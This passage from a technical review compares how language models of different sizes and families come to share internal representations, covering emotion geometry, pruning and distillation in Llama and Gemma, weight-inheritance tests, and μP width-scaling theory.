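The gap is much smaller for some concepts. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared how twelve models arrange 21 emotion categories, such as happy, guilty and nervous. The models were the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B. Jeong ran each model on short passages about each emotion, averaged the activations at the last token, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. Jeong then computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for each of the 210 pairs of emotions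 and correlated the rankings of these similarities across models.

The chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.919, the highest score for any two different models. This is as high as the correlation between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B (0.918). Excluding Gemma, the other nine pairs of chat models average about 0.82, and the lowest scores 0.742. The chat version of Gemma 3 1B scored much lower, between 0.53 and 0.63 against the others. Its activations nearly all point in the same direction, which makes cosines unreliable.

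Jeong attributes the high Llama score to family identity. If that is right, family adds only about 0.1 to the agreement already found between models with different developers and tokenizers. Much of that agreement could come from a simple split between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Jeong offers three explanations for it that the data can't distinguish: the training objective, overlapping training text, and the way people write about emotions.

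Jeong also treats the depth at which the emotions are most distinct as a family trait, since it is 39.3% in the 3B Llama model and 37.5% in the 8B. But it is 40.6% in Mistral 7B, so the 3B Llama model is closer to Mistral 7B on this measure than to the 8B Llama model.

The two Llama models are also related more directly than by family, because Meta made the 3B model from the 8B.

### Small models made from large ones

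According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta created the 1B and 3B models by first *pruning* Llama 3.1 8B, which means deleting parts of the network and adjusting the remaining weights. It then trained both models by distillation, using the token scores of the 8B and 70B models as targets.

Pruning gives the small model some of the large model's neurons and coordinates. Distillation passes on only the large model's outputs, so the small model can start from random weights.

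*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) introduces a test for inherited weights that works between models of different sizes. In Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate value and an "up" value. The test matches the two models' neurons once by gate value and once by up value, then checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are unrelated, the matchings should agree only by chance.

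Zhu and colleagues applied the test to every pair of layers to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were probably the source of each layer in Meta's 3B and 1B models. In the first layer, the 3B model's 8,192 neurons matched neurons spread across all 14,336 in the 8B model. The inherited neurons were therefore still recognisable after Meta's further training. However, a rough calculation suggests that layers would pass the test's cutoff if about 3% of their neurons matched consistently, so the result shows common descent but doesn't measure how many neurons survived.

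Training on the same text did not produce this kind of match. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7B models on one dataset, with different starting weights and a different data order. At four checkpoints, up to 18 billion tokens, the test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. If the models were independent, at least one of four p-values would be as low as 0.027 about one time in ten, so the last result may be due to chance. It could also be an early sign of the neurons that recur between independent training runs. Models that different groups had trained from scratch with the Llama 7B design also tested as independent.

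An MLP trained to imitate another one closely can develop matching neurons even if it inherits no weights. Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, replaced one MLP with a randomly initialised one twice as wide, and trained it to reproduce the old MLP's outputs. The new neurons matched those of Llama 2 far better than chance, and the result held in all 32 layers. This fits Yamins and Nayebi's argument that if two networks agree closely enough, their neurons must match. Ordinary distillation constrains only the final output, so it probably affects neurons much less.

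Gemma 2 is a case of distillation without any reported pruning. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, trained the 27B model from scratch, but trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger one. For each context c, the small model minimises

−Σ P_T(w | c) log P_S(w | c)

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, P_T is the larger model's probability for the token and P_S is the small model's. The 9B model's teacher was apparently the 27B. The amount of training text also differed, with 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model and 8 trillion for the 9B. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the next generation used distillation too.

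A common teacher should make two models' final layers more alike. Let x and y be two models' final activations on the same text, and u_w and v_w the vectors that convert them into scores for token w. If both models reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly, then for any two tokens w and w′,

x · (u_w − u_w′) = y · (v_w − v_w′)

With enough tokens to cover every direction in both final layers, these equations make each model's final-layer activation a linear function of the other's. Two models trained separately on the same text also share a target, the true probability of each next token. But the text provides only one token at each position, while a teacher provides probabilities for many tokens, including any errors in those probabilities.

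Pythia avoids this problem because Biderman and colleagues trained every size separately, and they do not report using a teacher model. The table groups the main results comparing sizes by how the developers made the models.

| Models | Origin of the smaller models | Results between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Trained separately | CKA (Yenugula; Brown and colleagues), linear maps and weights (Yenugula), stitches, probes and dictionaries (Chen and colleagues), feature matching (Lan and colleagues) |
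| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Both distilled from a larger model | Stitches, dictionaries and language steering (Chen and colleagues), trait steering (Bello and colleagues), feature matching (Lan and colleagues; Son and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Pruned from the 8B, then distilled | CKA between 1B and 3B, layer matching (Shah and Khosla; Sudakov and colleagues), emotions (Jeong) |
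| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Not established | Layer prediction (Csordás and colleagues), layer matching (Shah and Khosla; Sudakov and colleagues), CKA (Yang and colleagues), steering (Vitenko) |

Only the Pythia results clearly show agreement between models of different sizes that were trained independently of each other and of any teacher model. The Qwen results can't count as evidence of independent convergence unless the training history rules out pruning and distillation.

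Inheritance doesn't seem necessary for broad agreement. Average CKA across layers was at least as high between Pythia 410M and 1.4B as between the two Llama 3.2 models, and passing activations from the small model to the large one did about as much damage in Gemma 2 as in Pythia. These comparisons are loose because the studies used different layers, sizes and inputs, but they don't show clearly closer agreement in the families with inheritance. Inheritance matters more for claims about single neurons. If the neurons of Llama 3.2 3B turned out to match the 8B model's well, the obvious explanation would be that Meta had copied them.

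### Learning the same features at different widths

Two networks of different widths can learn similar features from the same text even when neither inherits anything from the other. Whether they do depends partly on how the developer scales the starting weights and learning rates with width.

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of d features. In standard setups the output weights start at a size of about 1/√d, so that d random terms add up to roughly 1. During training, the features change together in directions that improve the output, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If every feature changes by 1, the output can move by d × 1/√d, or √d, which is 32 at a width of 1024 and 64 at a width of 4096.

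To keep the output stable, the developer has to lower the learning rate as the network gets wider. The features of a very wide network then barely move from their random starting values, which researchers call *lazy* training. According to *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026), Yang and Hu (2021) introduced the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, so that wide networks could learn features and remain stable. It shrinks the output weights to about 1/d, so that the output moves by about 1 at any width, and adjusts the starting weights and learning rates of the other layers accordingly. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) gives the two conditions that μP is meant to satisfy: neither the size of the activations nor their change after a training step should grow or shrink with width.

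*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compared several ways of scaling the weights in three-layer networks of increasing width. Only under μP did the amount the features changed, relative to their starting values, stay stable as width grew. Under μP, how far the features move depends on a separate constant, as Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*.

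Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks that move their features equally far also learn the same ones. They used μP to train image networks and transformers at a range of widths, showing each network the same kind of data for the same number of steps. Once the networks were wide enough, they agreed in many ways:

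- their loss curves were nearly identical
- they gave similar scores to the correct answer on individual test examples
- their attention patterns matched
- their Gram matrices, which CKA compares, became more alike as width increased.

On harder tasks, networks of different widths had the same loss only early in training. The narrower ones later fell behind, starting with the narrowest. A width of about 128 was enough to keep up with wider networks throughout training on CIFAR-5m, a set of small images. The larger images of ImageNet required a width of about 512, and one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, required about 4000.

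The theory behind μP also suggests why two networks can have similar overall geometry even when their individual neurons don't match. It predicts that, in the limit of infinite width, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't depend on the starting weights. Each entry of the Gram matrix, divided by the width, is an average over those neurons. Two networks with 1024 and 2048 neurons therefore have similar averages, just as two opinion polls can agree without interviewing the same people. Their CKA would be high even if no neuron in one had an exact match in the other.

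These results apply only loosely to real model families. Vyas and colleagues varied only width, while most families also vary depth. Pythia's settings largely follow GPT-3's rather than μP, though they come close to one of μP's rules. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so an activation that sums d inputs can shift by about d times that rate. μP therefore lowers the learning rate of layers that compute such sums in proportion to 1/d. Pythia comes close to this because its learning rate multiplied by its width stays between 0.31 and 0.61 while the width grows tenfold.

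Even if Pythia followed μP fully, we would expect the representations of its different-sized models to be most alike early in training and less alike by the end. The models trained on 300 billion tokens of varied text, and most are narrower than the width of 4000 that the much smaller Wikitext-103 required. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers could test this prediction by repeating the CKA and linear-map comparisons throughout training.

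No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Vyas and colleagues' comparison of representations on language models. Recent work on μP is mostly about whether the best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes the usual conjecture that learning rates transfer because networks of different widths learn features in the same way. Successful transfer is therefore at best indirect evidence that the features match.

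### What the larger model has room for

Larger models predict text better, so two sizes can't have exactly the same representations. The difference may come from capacity. If training favours the most useful features, a small model would learn those until it ran out of capacity, while a large model would learn the same features and then add others.

If a small model represents the 1000 most useful features and a large one represents the 3000 most useful, all of the small model's features would have a partner, but only a third of the large model's would. We expect the shared features to cover what most text requires, such as common words, grammar and broad topics, and the large model's other features to cover rarer subjects and finer distinctions.

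Earlier results are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues found that stitching from a larger model to a smaller one degraded performance less than stitching in the other direction, and that structural features transferred more consistently than semantic ones.

Vyas and colleagues found a further sign of a common core when they averaged the outputs of many narrow networks trained from different random weights. If each network had missed different things, averaging should have filled many of the gaps. It helped somewhat, but a single wide network still did better, so the narrow networks seem to share many weaknesses. This evidence is indirect, because averaging the networks' outputs does not pool their features and would dilute any feature that only a few of them had learned.

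The core that the models share may also be hard to describe as a list of features, because a small model can represent features in overlapping directions instead of dropping them.

Jeong found that activations point in more varied directions in larger models, which would be consistent with less crowding. The average cosine between activations for unrelated sentences fell as width increased across the twelve models (a correlation of −0.88). But most of those models come from different families, so the trend could reflect differences between families instead of size. The trend doesn't appear between the two Llama models. Their base versions have almost the same average cosine (0.649 for the 3B and 0.642 for the 8B), and the larger model's is slightly higher in the chat versions.

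Finally, a narrow network might simply learn more slowly, rather than lack capacity. Vyas and colleagues studied this in small networks and image classifiers by dividing the task into components that a network learns at different speeds. The speeds were nearly the same at every width, but in narrower networks more of the task fell into the slow components. If the same is true of language models, a fully trained small model should resemble an earlier checkpoint of the large one more than the finished version. If capacity is the limit, the small model should still lack some of the large model's features however long it trains.
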